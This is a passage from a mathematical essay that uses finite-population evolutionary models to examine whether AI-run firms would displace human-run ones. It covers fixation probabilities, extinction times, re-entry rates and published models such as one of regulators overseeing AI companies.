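Scarcity could have the opposite effect. Some customers may want a person in charge, for example of a funeral home or a children's nursery, and they may pay more as human-run firms become harder to find. To keep the numbers comparable, suppose AI-run firms have a relative fitness of 1.1 when there are seventy or fewer of them and 0.9 when there are more. The industry then tends toward about seventy AI-run firms and thirty human-run ones, whichever type is more common at the start.

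Under the replicator equation, such a mixture would last forever, but among 100 firms one type must eventually take over. The probability that AI-run firms do so is 92.2% starting from thirty AI-run firms, 97.7% from seventy and 98.4% from ninety. The starting number makes little difference because the industry usually returns to its balance before either type dies out, and what happens after that doesn't depend on where it started. AI-run firms usually take over because, from that balance, human-run firms die out after a net loss of thirty firms, while AI-run firms would have to lose seventy.

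Traulsen and colleagues found the same flat pattern in a population of twenty. The type that was the minority at the balance point won about 15% of the time, whether it started with a quarter or three quarters of the population. Doubling the strength of selection lowered its chance of winning to about 2%.

Human-run firms have the advantage whenever there are fewer than thirty of them, so they die out only if a run of bad luck removes all thirty despite that advantage. This can take extremely long, so the 97.7% should not be read as a forecast of displacement. *Non-Gaussian fluctuations arising from finite populations* (Claussen and Traulsen, 2004) works out a pure case of scarcity, in which individuals earn something only from dealing with the other type. While both types survive, the number of each follows the same distribution as the number of heads in N coin tosses. In an industry of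 100 firms, AI would run between 40 and 60 of them about 96% of the time, and the chance of finding no human-run firms would be comparable to that of tossing a hundred heads in a row.

Human-run firms are probably more like the funeral home in some industries and more like the slow supplier in others. Both effects could also occur in the same industry, if AI-run firms prefer to trade with each other while some customers seek out people. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, so the ratios that the formula converts into a probability are assumptions.

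### Ten firms, a hundred, a thousand

With r fixed at 1.05, the number of firms determines how far chance can override the advantage:

| Firms | One AI-run firm takes over | The same with r = 1 | AI-run firms take over from half | A lone human-run firm takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3% | 10% | 56.1% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 1% | 92.0% | 0.038% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.1% | over 99.99% | 3 in 10^23 |

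With ten firms, every probability in the table is close to what chance alone would give. With a thousand, AI-run firms that start with half the industry are practically certain to win. As a rule of thumb, the outcome depends on chance when the number of firms times the advantage, r − 1, is well below 1, and on selection when that product is well above 1. The product is 0.5, 5 and 50 in the three rows.

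Simulations in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* show the same contrast before any strategy has died out. In each run, a strategy with an advantage starts with 20% of the population. After a few generations, its share varies widely between runs with 100 individuals but hardly at all between runs with 10,000.

Thresholds are also harder to cross in larger populations. With the same fitness values of 0.9 and 1.1 and the threshold still at 30% of firms, a single AI-run firm in an industry of ten takes over with probability 9.4%. This is barely less than the 10% it would have by luck alone, since two or three lucky replacements are enough to cross the threshold. In an industry of a thousand, the number of AI-run firms would have to pass 300 while they were at a disadvantage, and the chance of a takeover is less than one in a quadrillion.

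The number of firms can even determine which type has the advantage. Taylor and colleagues give an example with two strategies, relabeled here as types of firm. An AI-run firm earns 3.1 from dealing with another AI-run firm and 1.02 from dealing with a human-run firm. A human-run firm earns 3 from dealing with an AI-run firm and 1 from dealing with another human-run firm. AI-run firms earn more from either type of partner, so they would always win in an infinite population. But both types earn much more from AI-run partners, and a firm cannot be its own partner. In an industry of twenty firms, a lone AI-run firm therefore deals only with human-run firms and earns 1.02, while each human-run firm has one AI-run partner among nineteen and earns 1.11 on average.

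Taylor and colleagues calculate that with these payoffs, selection favors the type that earns less from each partner in populations of up to 30. In populations of 31 to 50, a lone newcomer of either type is less likely to take over than it would be by chance alone. The type that earns more from each partner has the advantage in every mix of the two types only in populations of 102 or more.

In another of their examples, every firm earns 3 from a human-run partner and 1 from an AI-run partner, whatever its own type. A human-run firm can't partner with itself, so it has one fewer of the more profitable partners than an AI-run firm does. In an industry of 100 firms, a lone AI-run firm then takes over with probability 1.5%, and a lone human-run firm with probability 0.5%. Taylor and colleagues use the term spite for this effect, in which a type can spread by being worth less to others. Even a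 small gap in what the two types earn from the same partners outweighs the effect in a large industry, where one partner makes little difference.

### Does it follow that human-run firms vanish?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that companies will have to rely more on AI to stay competitive, and that those "that use AIs best will dominate the marketplace". Concluding that human-run firms will die out requires several more assumptions. The companies that use AI best might be human-run, if the best use of AI leaves the main decisions to people. And one type of firm can dominate a market for a very long time without eliminating the other, as in the example with a premium on scarcity.

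Even if AI-run firms are the better type, the payoffs must meet a condition given in *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues, 2017). Applied to firms, it requires AI-run firms to earn more than human-run firms whether their partner is AI-run or human-run. Copying must also respond to those earnings, and the industry must be large enough to rule out reversals like the one among twenty firms.

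Under these conditions, Chumley and colleagues prove that the better type's chance of takeover is greater than its initial share and lies between two expressions of the same form as the constant-fitness formula. Their proof covers a process in which newcomers replace the whole population at once each generation, so the result does not depend on firms closing one at a time.

The displacement argument requires more than AI-run firms being fitter in most mixtures. In the threshold example, they were fitter in 69 of the 99 possible mixtures, yet a lone AI-run firm still failed 99.8% of the time. In the scarcity example, they were fitter in 70 of the 99. The argument holds only if AI-run firms stay ahead both when they are new and deal mostly with human-run firms, and when human-run firms have become rare enough to be sought after. Evidence from mixtures where both types are common would not show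 whether either condition holds.

The condition that AI-run firms are better also leaves out how many of them there are at the start. With a constant advantage of 5%, human-run firms will very probably vanish if fifty of the hundred firms are already AI-run. If only one is, human-run firms will very probably survive, at least until somebody founds another AI-run firm. The displacement argument depends on the assumption that many companies automate at about the same time. This is plausible, since they can all buy the same AI systems, but it is a claim about entry and conversion that does not follow from the advantage alone.

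It is also risky to infer from the extinction of human-run firms that AI-run firms had an advantage. Suppose that half of a town's ten cafés are AI-run, and years later all of them are. This outcome has a probability of 56% if r = 1.05 and 50% if AI-run cafés have no advantage, so it is almost no evidence that AI runs cafés better. In an industry of a hundred firms, again half AI-run at the start, the same outcome would be 1.8 times as likely with the advantage as without it, which is still weak evidence.

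## Calculating how long extinction takes

Human-run firms can last for centuries even when they are very likely to die out eventually. The running example has 100 firms, ten replacements a year and r = 1.05. If AI runs half the firms at the start, human-run firms die out with probability 92%, but it takes an average of about 5,000 replacements, or 500 years, until one type is gone. With r = 2, the average is about 84 years.

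### Two waiting times

There are two common measures of how long a takeover takes. The absorption time is the expected number of steps until only one type of firm is left, whichever type that is. The conditional fixation time is the average over only those histories in which AI-run firms win. *Fixation times on directed graphs* also defines an extinction time, for histories in which the new type fails. *Analysis on the stochastic evolution process of low-carbon transformation for supplier groups* applies the first two measures to firms, in this case construction suppliers that choose between high-carbon and low-carbon production.

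Let t(i) be the absorption time when AI runs i firms. One step passes, and the number of AI-run firms then falls, stays the same or rises, so

t(i) = 1 + T⁻(i) · t(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] · t(i) + T⁺(i) · t(i + 1),

with t(0) = t(N) = 0. The conditional time τ(i) has to leave out the histories that AI-run firms lose. The usual method is to follow the product φ(i)τ(i), where φ(i) is the chance of takeover. A step then adds φ(i) instead of 1, because it counts only if AI-run firms go on to win:

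φ(i)τ(i) = φ(i) + T⁻(i) · φ(i − 1)τ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] · φ(i)τ(i) + T⁺(i) · φ(i + 1)τ(i + 1).

In the three-firm industry with r = 2, each recursion is a pair of equations with two unknowns. Starting from one AI-run firm, the absorption time is 4.7 steps and the conditional fixation time is 5.8.

For any number of firms, Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, give the solutions for a single newcomer side by side:

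t(1) = φ(1) · Σₖ Σₗ γ(l + 1)⋯γ(k) / T⁺(l)

τ(1) = Σₖ Σₗ φ(l) · γ(l + 1)⋯γ(k) / T⁺(l)

The index k runs from 1 to N − 1, and l runs from 1 to k. As before, γ is the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise, and the product equals 1 when l = k. When neither type of firm has an advantage, the first sum simplifies to N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) and the second to N(N − 1). For 100 firms, the first is 518 steps and the second is 9,900, about 19 times as many.

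The table converts both into years at ten replacements a year, for an industry that starts with one AI-run firm among 100:

| r | Chance that AI-run firms win | Years until either type has won | Years if AI-run firms win | Years if they lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 52 | 990 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 68 | 775 | 33 |
| 2 | 50% | 71 | 134 | 7 |

A larger fitness advantage makes a successful takeover much faster but slightly lengthens the wait until either type has won. Most contests at r = 1 end early because the newcomer's type dies out, and a stronger newcomer more often survives into a long contest. The third column, which rises when the fitness of AI-run firms doubles, therefore doesn't measure how quickly they displace human-run firms.

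### A shortcut and where it fails

For large populations, Antal and Scheuring derive an approximation to the conditional fixation time. With constant fitness it becomes

τ(1) ≈ N ln N · (r + 1)/(r − 1).

For 100 firms and r = 2, this approximation gives about 1,380 steps, or 138 years, close to the exact figure of 1,342 steps. For r = 1.05, it gives 18,900 steps, but the exact figure is about 7,750.

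The larger number is impossible. *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo, 2026) shows that when any individual can replace any other and fitness is constant, the conditional time is longest at r = 1, so it cannot exceed 9,900 steps for any r. The shortcut fails because, for a small advantage, the time depends roughly on the logarithm of N(r − 1), which is 5 here, rather than the logarithm of N. The shortcut becomes more accurate only slowly as the industry grows, and with 10,000 firms its estimate is still more than a third too high.

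The logarithm comes from the slow start and end of a takeover. *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Hathcock and Strogatz, 2018) compares these to collecting a set of coupons at random, where the last few take longest because most draws produce one the collector already has. Similarly, once nearly all firms are AI-run, most newcomers copy one AI-run firm and replace another, leaving the number of each type unchanged. With r = 2, the number of AI-run firms takes 87 years to climb from one to ninety, and the last ten human-run firms take another 47 years to disappear. When only one is left, the removal draw takes ten years on average to pick it.

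### Closures or conversions

If human-run firms are replaced only when firms close, extinction is slow however good AI-run firms are. Suppose that r is infinite, so every newcomer copies an AI-run firm. With ten closures a year, AI-run firms that start from a single firm still take 518 steps on average, or 52 years, to replace the other 99, because closures fall on both types at random. Even if every closure hit a human-run firm, removing all 99 would take about ten years.

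If existing firms can switch type and each of the 100 reconsiders once a year, the industry goes through 100 steps a year instead of ten. Under the same rule and with r = 2, the takeover then takes about 14 years instead of the 138 from the shortcut. Pairwise comparison takes twice as many steps, so the takeover lasts about 27 years, or a little over two if firms compare monthly. Altrock and Traulsen note this factor of two for types with no advantage, and it holds exactly for any constant advantage.

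A transition within a few years, like the one in Critch's production web, therefore requires existing firms to convert to AI, unless firms start closing at many times the usual rate. So the decisions of existing managers and owners matter more than bankruptcies. But refusing some conversions does little to delay AI-run firms that have a large advantage. If human managers turn down one in twenty conversions, the time rises from 27 years to 29, whereas the same refusals would cancel a 5% advantage.

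The long times also limit what the model can predict. The value of r is unlikely to stay at 1.05 for 775 years while AI systems, laws and customers change, and something else would almost certainly alter the contest before it ended. The figure is more useful as an indication of how weak a 5% advantage is when it works only through the choices of new founders.

### Either type takes equally long to win

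If 99 firms are AI-run, one is human-run and r = 1.05, human-run firms have a 0.038% chance of taking over. When they do, the takeover lasts 775 years on average, exactly as long as one that starts from a single AI-run firm among 99 human-run firms. Antal and Scheuring prove that the two averages are equal for any payoffs. They call this surprising, since one would expect the weaker type to take longer.

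The proof uses the same reversal of histories that explained the gap between the two types' chances. A history and its reverse have the same length, and every reverse is less likely by the same factor of 125, so the disadvantage makes victories rarer without changing the proportions of short and long ones. A detour reduces the probability of a history by the same factor for both types, because it contains as many gains as losses.

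Hathcock and Strogatz show that, when fitness is constant, the match covers the whole distribution of times. A type with fitness r and one with fitness 1/r are therefore equally likely to finish within any given period, if they take over. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues find that this symmetry holds only if the network of who can copy whom connects everybody to everybody or forms a ring. If founders copy only firms they trade with, a takeover by AI-run firms and one by human-run firms could take different lengths of time.

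### When a better type takes longer

A constant fitness advantage shortens a successful takeover, but an advantage that shrinks as the type spreads may lengthen it. In *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes*, Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) study a type that is always at least as fit as its rival and has the largest advantage when rare. If the advantage is weak, successful takeovers take longer on average than they would with no advantage. The delay is about 10% in one example with twenty individuals, where the advantage vanishes once the type has more than eleven members, and it reaches 400% in some cases where the advantage is step-like.

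Part of the reason is that an advantage when rare changes which contests end in victory. Without this advantage, a type that bad luck reduces to a few individuals late in the contest usually dies out. The advantage lets it recover and continue the contest. Some very long contests that would have ended in defeat therefore end in a win, which raises the average length of winning contests.

AI-run firms could follow this pattern if the first ones in an industry win customers with low prices or round-the-clock service, and the last human-run firms keep the customers who insist on dealing with people. Slow replacement of human-run firms would then not be evidence that AI-run firms had no advantage.

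### Averages that describe few industries

Starting from one AI-run firm with r = 1.05, the mean absorption time is 68 years, but hardly any industry would be decided at around that time. About half of these contests end within ten years, nearly always because the AI-run firm closes before any other firm copies it. The few that end in a takeover by AI-run firms last 775 years on average.

Even among successful takeovers, the time taken varies widely around the average. If neither type has an advantage, Hathcock and Strogatz's results imply a standard deviation of about 54% of the mean. In the industry of 100 firms, the mean is 990 years and the median about 860. One takeover in ten finishes within about 460 years, and one in ten takes more than about 1,690. Long takeovers are common because the number of AI-run firms can rise and fall many times before it reaches 100, whereas there are few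 ways to get there quickly.

A clear advantage narrows the range of extinction times. With r = 2, the mean is 134 years and the standard deviation is roughly 29. As an industry grows, the standard deviation shrinks slowly relative to the mean, because the mean grows like N ln N and the standard deviation like N.

Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015), in *When the mean is not enough*, calculate complete distributions of takeover times for populations of 100 that start with ten newcomers. Several of these distributions are so broad and lopsided that the mean describes them poorly. Their method avoids simulation, which is impractical when takeovers are rare or takeover times grow exponentially with population size. For a claim about displacement, the chance that human-run firms are gone by a stated year would be more useful than the mean or the median.

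### When both types persist

Suppose the rarer type has a 10% advantage, as in the earlier scarcity example, except that the two types now balance at an even split. To die out, a type has to shrink from fifty firms to none while the odds at each level favor its recovery by 1.1 to 1.

These odds multiply. For 100 firms the barrier is 1.1^49, or about 107, and for 1,000 firms it is 1.1^499, which is above 10^20. The next table gives the average number of years until either type is gone, starting from an even split, if a tenth of the firms are replaced each year:

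| Firms | No advantage | r = 1.05 | 10% advantage for the rarer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 64 | 73 |
| 100 | 690 | 500 | 5,400 |
| 1,000 | 6,900 | 940 | 2 × 10^21 |

With ten firms, the three assumptions give almost the same result. With a thousand, extinction under the last assumption takes more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe, so it can be mathematically certain yet have little practical meaning. In the earlier example, where the balance is seventy AI-run and thirty human-run firms, human-run firms last roughly 2,000 years. That balance is less stable because thirty firms are easier to lose than fifty.

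Antal and Scheuring show that the time to extinction grows exponentially with population size when each type does better while rare. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) finds that, in games where strategies lie on a line, two strategies on the same side of the equilibrium compete until one is gone, in a time proportional to the population size, while two on opposite sides coexist for an exponentially long time. With three strategies, the first to go extinct is one of the two on the same side. If degrees of delegation behaved like this, one kind of heavily automated firm might eliminate another long before human-run firms died out.

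The long-run distribution can't describe a long-lived mixture, because in the long run only one type of firm remains. A quasi-stationary distribution can. Hou, Yan and Zhou (2026), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes*, define it as a distribution that stays the same over time among cases where extinction has not happened yet. Under this distribution, in the industry of 100 firms with a 10% advantage for the rarer type, the probability that between 40 and 60 firms are AI-run is about 60%.

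Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, describe the process in two stages. The population first settles into the mixture, after which its starting point no longer matters. From then on, it has a small, constant chance per unit of time of reaching one of the two uniform states. Because that chance is constant, a mixed industry that has lasted a thousand years has the same expected remaining time as one that has just settled.

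In the industry of 100 firms, the chance of losing a type is about 1 in 5,400 each year, or a little under 2% in a century. But an economy has many industries. Among 500 separate industries of this kind, one would lose a type about every eleven years, and in half of these cases the lost type would be the AI-run one.

Close calls would not give a reliable warning either. *Threatening excursions in large population quasi-stationary birth and death systems* (2026) finds that a population leaving its usual range may cross the boundary several times in a short period. Five dips in the number of human-run firms within a few years might therefore be one episode rather than five separate signs of decline.

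Whether a mixture counts as lasting can also depend on the definition. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, show that some stable mixtures in the replicator equation have no metastable counterpart in the Moran process, even in a large population. Their criterion requires the chance of takeover to level off strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture of seventy AI-run and thirty human-run firms would fail it in a large industry, because AI-run firms would almost always take over eventually. The wait would still be exponentially long, so failing the criterion does not mean that human-run firms are about to vanish.

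Human-run firms may instead do worse when they are rare, because they may depend on shared suppliers, on accountants who know how to work with them, or on a supply of trained managers. Hou and colleagues analyze populations like this, which shrink when they are below a threshold size and recover when they are above it. A population that starts well below the threshold soon dies out, one that starts well above it usually settles into a long-lived state, and one that starts exactly at it has about an even chance of either. The range of starting sizes for which the outcome depends on chance grows only with the square root of the population scale. In a large industry, a fairly small difference in the number of surviving human-run firms could therefore separate early extinction from very long survival.

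## Letting human-run firms return: re-entry rates and the long-run balance

Under the copying rule, a type of firm that disappears can never return. But somebody could still found a human-run firm after the last one had closed. To allow for this, we add a re-entry rate μ, the chance that a new firm is human-run even though its founder copied an AI-run one. In the running example of 100 firms, ten replacements a year and r = 1.05, a re-entry rate of 0.1% gives an all-AI industry one new human-run firm per century on average.

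AI-run firms also need an entry rate, ν, which is the chance that a new firm is AI-run even though its founder copied a human-run one. If both rates are above zero, no state is absorbing. The process is then ergodic, which here means that it can get from any state to any other and that the share of time it spends in each state settles in the long run. Veller and Hayward (2015) explain in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* that these shares, which together form the stationary distribution, are unique, so they don't depend on where the process started.

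### Jumping between two uniform industries

When entrants are rare, the small-mutation limit makes the stationary distribution easier to calculate. An all-AI industry goes a long time without a human-run entrant. When one arrives, its type either dies out or takes over, and the industry is uniform again long before the next entrant appears. The industry is mixed for so little of the total time that it can be treated as jumping directly between two states, all-human and all-AI.

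*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) proves that, for any number of types, the long-run balance can be calculated from jumps between uniform states alone as the entry rates approach zero. The proof assumes that newcomers only copy existing firms unless they "mutate", that every mixed state is temporary, and that two entrants almost never arrive at the same moment. The chance of a jump from one uniform state to another is then the chance that an entrant of the new type appears, multiplied by the chance that its type takes over from that single entrant.

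For two types, the result follows from counting jumps. Write ρ_H for the chance that a lone human-run firm takes over and ρ_AI for the chance that a lone AI-run firm does. Over a very long period, the industry must jump from all-AI to all-human as often as it jumps back, so

(time all-AI) · μ · ρ_H = (time all-human) · ν · ρ_AI,

which gives

(time all-human) / (time all-AI) = (μ · ρ_H) / (ν · ρ_AI).

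In the running example, ρ_H is 0.038% and ρ_AI is 4.8%, which is 125 times as large. If the two entry rates are equal, the industry is all-human 1/126 of the time, or 0.8%.

That figure depends on the ratio of the entry rates. If AI-run entrants are ten times as common as human-run ones, the all-human share falls to 0.08%. If human-run entrants are ten times as common, it rises to 7.4%. If they are 125 times as common, the industry spends half its time in each state.

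Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with ten players and three strategies. When every kind of mistaken switch is equally likely, the whole group plays the second strategy about 6% of the time. If players of the second strategy become a hundred times less likely to switch by mistake, with payoffs unchanged, that figure rises to 87%. With fifty players, it is only 0.4% even after the same change, because the takeover probabilities in a larger group differ by much more than a factor of a hundred.

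The all-human share also responds to a difference in rates between directions, such as founders switching from human to AI management more often than the reverse. Lim (2020), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, instead varies the rates between two separate populations, investors and the people they entrust with money. Making one population mutate ten times as fast as the other, relative to its generation time, hardly changed the long-run shares. Such a change speeds up switching in both directions within that population.

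If one rate is zero and the other is positive, the industry ends up in a single state. If ν = 0 and μ > 0, an all-human industry lasts forever once it forms, so the long-run share of human-run firms is 100% for any value of r. If μ = 0 and ν > 0, the share is 0%. McAvoy's *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (2015) extends Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem to processes like these, which have a unique stationary distribution even though they can never leave some states.

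### How long human-run firms would take to return

The wait can be calculated from the same quantities as the shares, though not from the share formula itself. With μ at 0.1%, an all-AI industry gets one attempt a century. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.038%, so it takes 2,610 attempts on average. The expected wait from extinction until every firm is human-run again is about 260,000 years.

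Few people who want human-run firms back would insist on all hundred. A lone human-run entrant reaches m firms before its type dies out with probability

(r − 1) / (r^m − 1).

The chance of reaching twenty firms is 3.0%, about eighty times the chance of reaching a hundred, so the expected wait falls to 33 centuries. The table gives the wait for several targets, again with one attempt per century. The second-to-last column assumes that the AI advantage has disappeared, and the last assumes that founders have come to copy human-run firms 5% more readily than AI-run ones.

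| Human-run firms needed | AI-run firms ahead by 5% | No advantage | Human-run firms ahead by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 5 | 550 years | 500 years | 450 years |
| 20 | 3,300 years | 2,000 years | 1,300 years |
| 50 | 21,000 years | 5,000 years | 1,900 years |
| 100 | 260,000 years | 10,000 years | 2,100 years |

The choice of target changes the answer in the first column by a factor of 2,600, so anyone who uses a model like this to call a loss irreversible should say how many firms would count as a recovery. Removing the AI advantage is not enough for a quick recovery. In the last column, human-run firms have the advantage but would still need about 1,300 years to get back to twenty, because founders try only once a century and only about 8% of attempts get that far.

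A recovery can also be temporary. If the AI advantage is still 5%, an industry that is back to twenty human-run firms will have both types for another 290 years on average, and in almost 99% of cases the human-run firms then die out again.

Human-run firms are more likely to take over an industry if several start at once than if they start one by one. Fifty that start together in an industry of a hundred have an 8.0% chance of taking over. Fifty separate attempts, each starting after the last has failed, have a combined chance of 1.9%. The group does better because it can lose ten firms and still be large enough to recover, while a lone firm's attempt ends with the first closure.

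### When entrants come too often for the limit

The small-mutation limit requires each contest to end before the next entrant arrives. In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) work out how rare entrants must be. They measure the error as half the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between the true and approximate shares of time spent in each. If the two types cannot coexist stably, the error stays small as long as the entry rate μ is well below 1/(N ln N). For 100 firms that bound is about 0.2%, and keeping the error to a tenth requires a rate roughly a tenth as large, or 0.02%. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

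A re-entry rate of 0.1% is therefore too high for the shortcut to be safe. The exact shares are easy to get, because in the long run the industry must move from j to j + 1 human-run firms as often as it moves back:

ψ(j) · (chance of a rise from j) = ψ(j + 1) · (chance of a fall from j + 1),

where ψ(j) is the share of time with j human-run firms. Starting from j = 0, this gives each share in terms of the one before. With r = 1.05 and equal entry rates in both directions, the result is:

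| Entry rate, each way | No human-run firms | Both types | No AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-mutation limit | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 96% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 29% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 4% | 96% | 0.04% |

At 0.1%, the limit leaves out the 29% of the time when the industry is mixed. A lone human-run firm's type survives for 34 years on average, which is too long to ignore when entrants are a hundred years apart. The waiting times are more accurate. Solving the whole chain gives about 3,200 years until there are twenty human-run firms, close to the 3,300 from counting attempts.

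If each type does better while it is rare, the limit is almost useless. Wu and colleagues show that μ must then be below a value on the order of e^(−N)/√N, which is about 4 × 10^(−45) for 100 firms. Their result assumes an advantage that stays fixed as the population grows. With the milder 10% advantage for the rarer type described earlier, a mixed industry of 100 firms lasted 5,400 years. For the limit to apply, entrants would have to be much rarer than one in 5,400 years, so μ would have to be well below 0.002%. At any higher rate, new entrants would keep arriving while the mixture lasted, and human-run firms would seldom be absent for long.

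### A standing minority

Frequent re-entry can keep human-run firms going permanently without ever making them competitive. Let x be their share of the industry. Under the Moran process with mutation, in the form used by Harper and Fryer (2015), in *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations*, a newcomer copies a human-run firm with probability proportional to x and an AI-run one with probability proportional to r(1 − x). If a fraction μ of the second group become human-run anyway, and for the moment nobody switches the other way, the chance that a newcomer is human-run is

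[x + μr(1 − x)] / [x + r(1 − x)].

Closures remove human-run firms in proportion to their share, so the share holds steady when this expression equals x. Multiplying out and cancelling the factor 1 − x leaves

x = rμ / (r − 1).

For r = 1.05, the human-run minority's share of firms is 21 times the re-entry rate μ, or 2.1% at μ = 0.1% and 21% at μ = 1%. The formula reaches 100% at about μ = 4.8%, where re-entry fully offsets the AI advantage.

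The multiplier of 21 is the average number of firms that descend from one entrant, counting the entrant itself. In an industry where almost every firm is AI-run, an average of 1/1.05 newcomers copy a human-run firm before it closes, another 1/1.05 copy each of those, and so on, for a total of 21. Since a firm lasts ten years on average, one founding produces about 210 years of human-run business, counted across all the firms in its line. Most lines end after one or two firms, but a few grow long. In the example with a 21% minority, founders who depart from the AI model start a new human-run firm only about once every twelve years, and the other new human-run firms come from imitation.

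The multiplier shrinks quickly as the advantage grows. When r = 2, the multiplier is only 2, so a re-entry rate of 1% sustains a minority of 2%.

The formula describes a large industry. With rates of 1% in both directions, the balance falls from 21% to 17% because some copies of human-run firms become AI-run. Among 100 firms, chance changes the number of human-run firms so much that this balance is hard to see. In the exact distribution, the average is about twenty human-run firms, but the most likely number is one. There are none about 4% of the time and twenty or more about 40% of the time. In an industry of a thousand firms, their share would stay much closer to 17%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

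### Can the choice of re-entry rate produce any answer?

Economists had a similar argument in the 1990s about how groups settle on conventions. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added small, constant mutation rates to a model in which players adapt to one another. This drastically reduced the number of possible long-run outcomes. In a game with two stable conventions, for example, the group ends up spending nearly all its time in one of them.

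Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that the precision came from holding the mutation rate constant. In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose the first option and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each round, everyone chooses the option that would have been best against the previous round's choices. A group playing the first option therefore moves to the second once about 40% of its members deviate, while a group playing the second needs about 60% to deviate to move back. If deviations are very rare and equally likely whichever option the group is playing, the group spends almost all its time playing the second option, although the first pays everyone more.

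Now suppose players deviate less when things are going well. With 100 players, leaving the first convention takes about 40 simultaneous deviations and leaving the second takes about 60. If each player deviates with probability 0.1% under the first convention and 1% under the second, both events have probability proportional to 10^(−120), and the second convention is no longer favored. If the rate under the first convention were lower still, the group would spend most of its time in that convention.

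Bergin and Lipman prove that suitably chosen small mutation rates can approximate any long-run distribution that is possible without mutations. In a copying model of firms, every division of time between the all-human and all-AI states is possible without mutations, because both states are absorbing. So for any r, a modeler can pick entry rates that produce any long-run share of human-run firms.

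The objection is more serious for firms than for conventions. Bergin and Lipman point out that the earlier predictions hold if the rates differ only by a constant factor, so they can be overturned only if the rates shrink at different speeds. When newcomers copy and a single entrant can start a takeover, a constant factor is enough to change the long-run prediction, as in Fudenberg and Imhof's example with three strategies. In the small-mutation limit, the only entry rates that matter are how often people start human-run firms in an industry that has none and how often they start AI-run firms in an industry that has none, and data from industries that still have both types don't measure either rate.

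Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, a working paper that preceded their 2002 article *Evolution in games with endogenous mistake probabilities*, replied by deriving the rates instead of choosing them. In their model, a mutation is a mistake, and avoiding mistakes takes effort. A player chooses a mistake probability ε to maximize the payoff from the game minus δ · v(ε), where v is the effort needed to keep mistakes down to ε and δ is how much that effort matters. The best choice satisfies

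−v′(ε) = (loss from a mistake) / δ.

If v(ε) = ε − ln ε, which they use in an example, this becomes

ε = δ / (δ + loss).

Mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more are rarer, but as δ shrinks, the ratio between two mistake probabilities approaches a constant. In Bergin and Lipman's game, a mistake lowers the payoff by 4 under the first convention and by 6 under the second, so mistakes under the first are about one and a half times as likely, however small both probabilities become. That difference is too small to overturn the original result. It even strengthens the result, because the second convention was already harder to leave and now also has fewer mistakes.

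Van Damme and Weibull's result requires some regularity conditions on the effort function. They give an example that violates these conditions, where the long-run outcome need not be unique. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) disputes their explanation but not the result, which it argues arises because players focus on how much they would lose from a mistake, whether or not avoiding it takes effort.

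This reply rules out arbitrary entry rates for firms, since each rate has to follow from what the founder stands to lose. But van Damme and Weibull's rates describe mistakes, and in the running example only one kind of entry would be a mistake. If fitness follows earnings, someone who founds a human-run firm among AI-run ones earns about 5% less, while someone who founds an AI-run firm among human-run ones earns about 5% more and has no reason to avoid it. By their logic, ν would be much larger than μ, and the long-run share of human-run firms would fall below 0.8%. Their logic would also make μ depend on r. With their example function, doubling a founder's loss roughly halves μ when μ is small.

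However, people who bring back human-run firms would mostly do so on purpose. This is closer to the other common interpretation of mutation, as experimentation, which Bergin and Lipman expect to be more frequent when people are dissatisfied. If customers disliked an all-AI industry, founders might try human management more often after human-run firms had died out than before. The derivation that treats mutations as mistakes excludes this possibility, and no theorem establishes which interpretation is right for firms.

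### Three published models with AI in them

Several models of AI use these methods. The three below differ in whether a lost strategy can return, and none of them is about human-run and AI-run firms.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which 50 private regulators oversee 50 AI companies. A regulator either invests in good detection tools or does not, and a company is always safe, never safe, or safe only when its regulator has good tools. These two regulator strategies and three company strategies give six uniform states in the small-mutation limit.

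Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay regulators. A bounty rewards a regulator for catching an unsafe company. It fails because companies behave safely when their regulator is good, so a good regulator finds nothing to catch and stops investing in good tools. The companies then become unsafe again. The alternative, which they call a vigilant incentive, pays every regulator except those that miss unsafe conduct they should have caught. If poor regulators detect nothing, this works once the payment exceeds the extra cost of good tools, and many but not all regulators then invest in them.

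Good regulation can always return in this model because any strategy can reappear by mutation. Even where poor regulation is the equilibrium, a very small share of regulators are good on average over the long run. That result depends on the assumption that all mutations are equally likely. Rebuilding a profession of skilled inspectors after all of them had left would probably be harder than cutting an inspection budget, but both changes occur at the same rate in the model.

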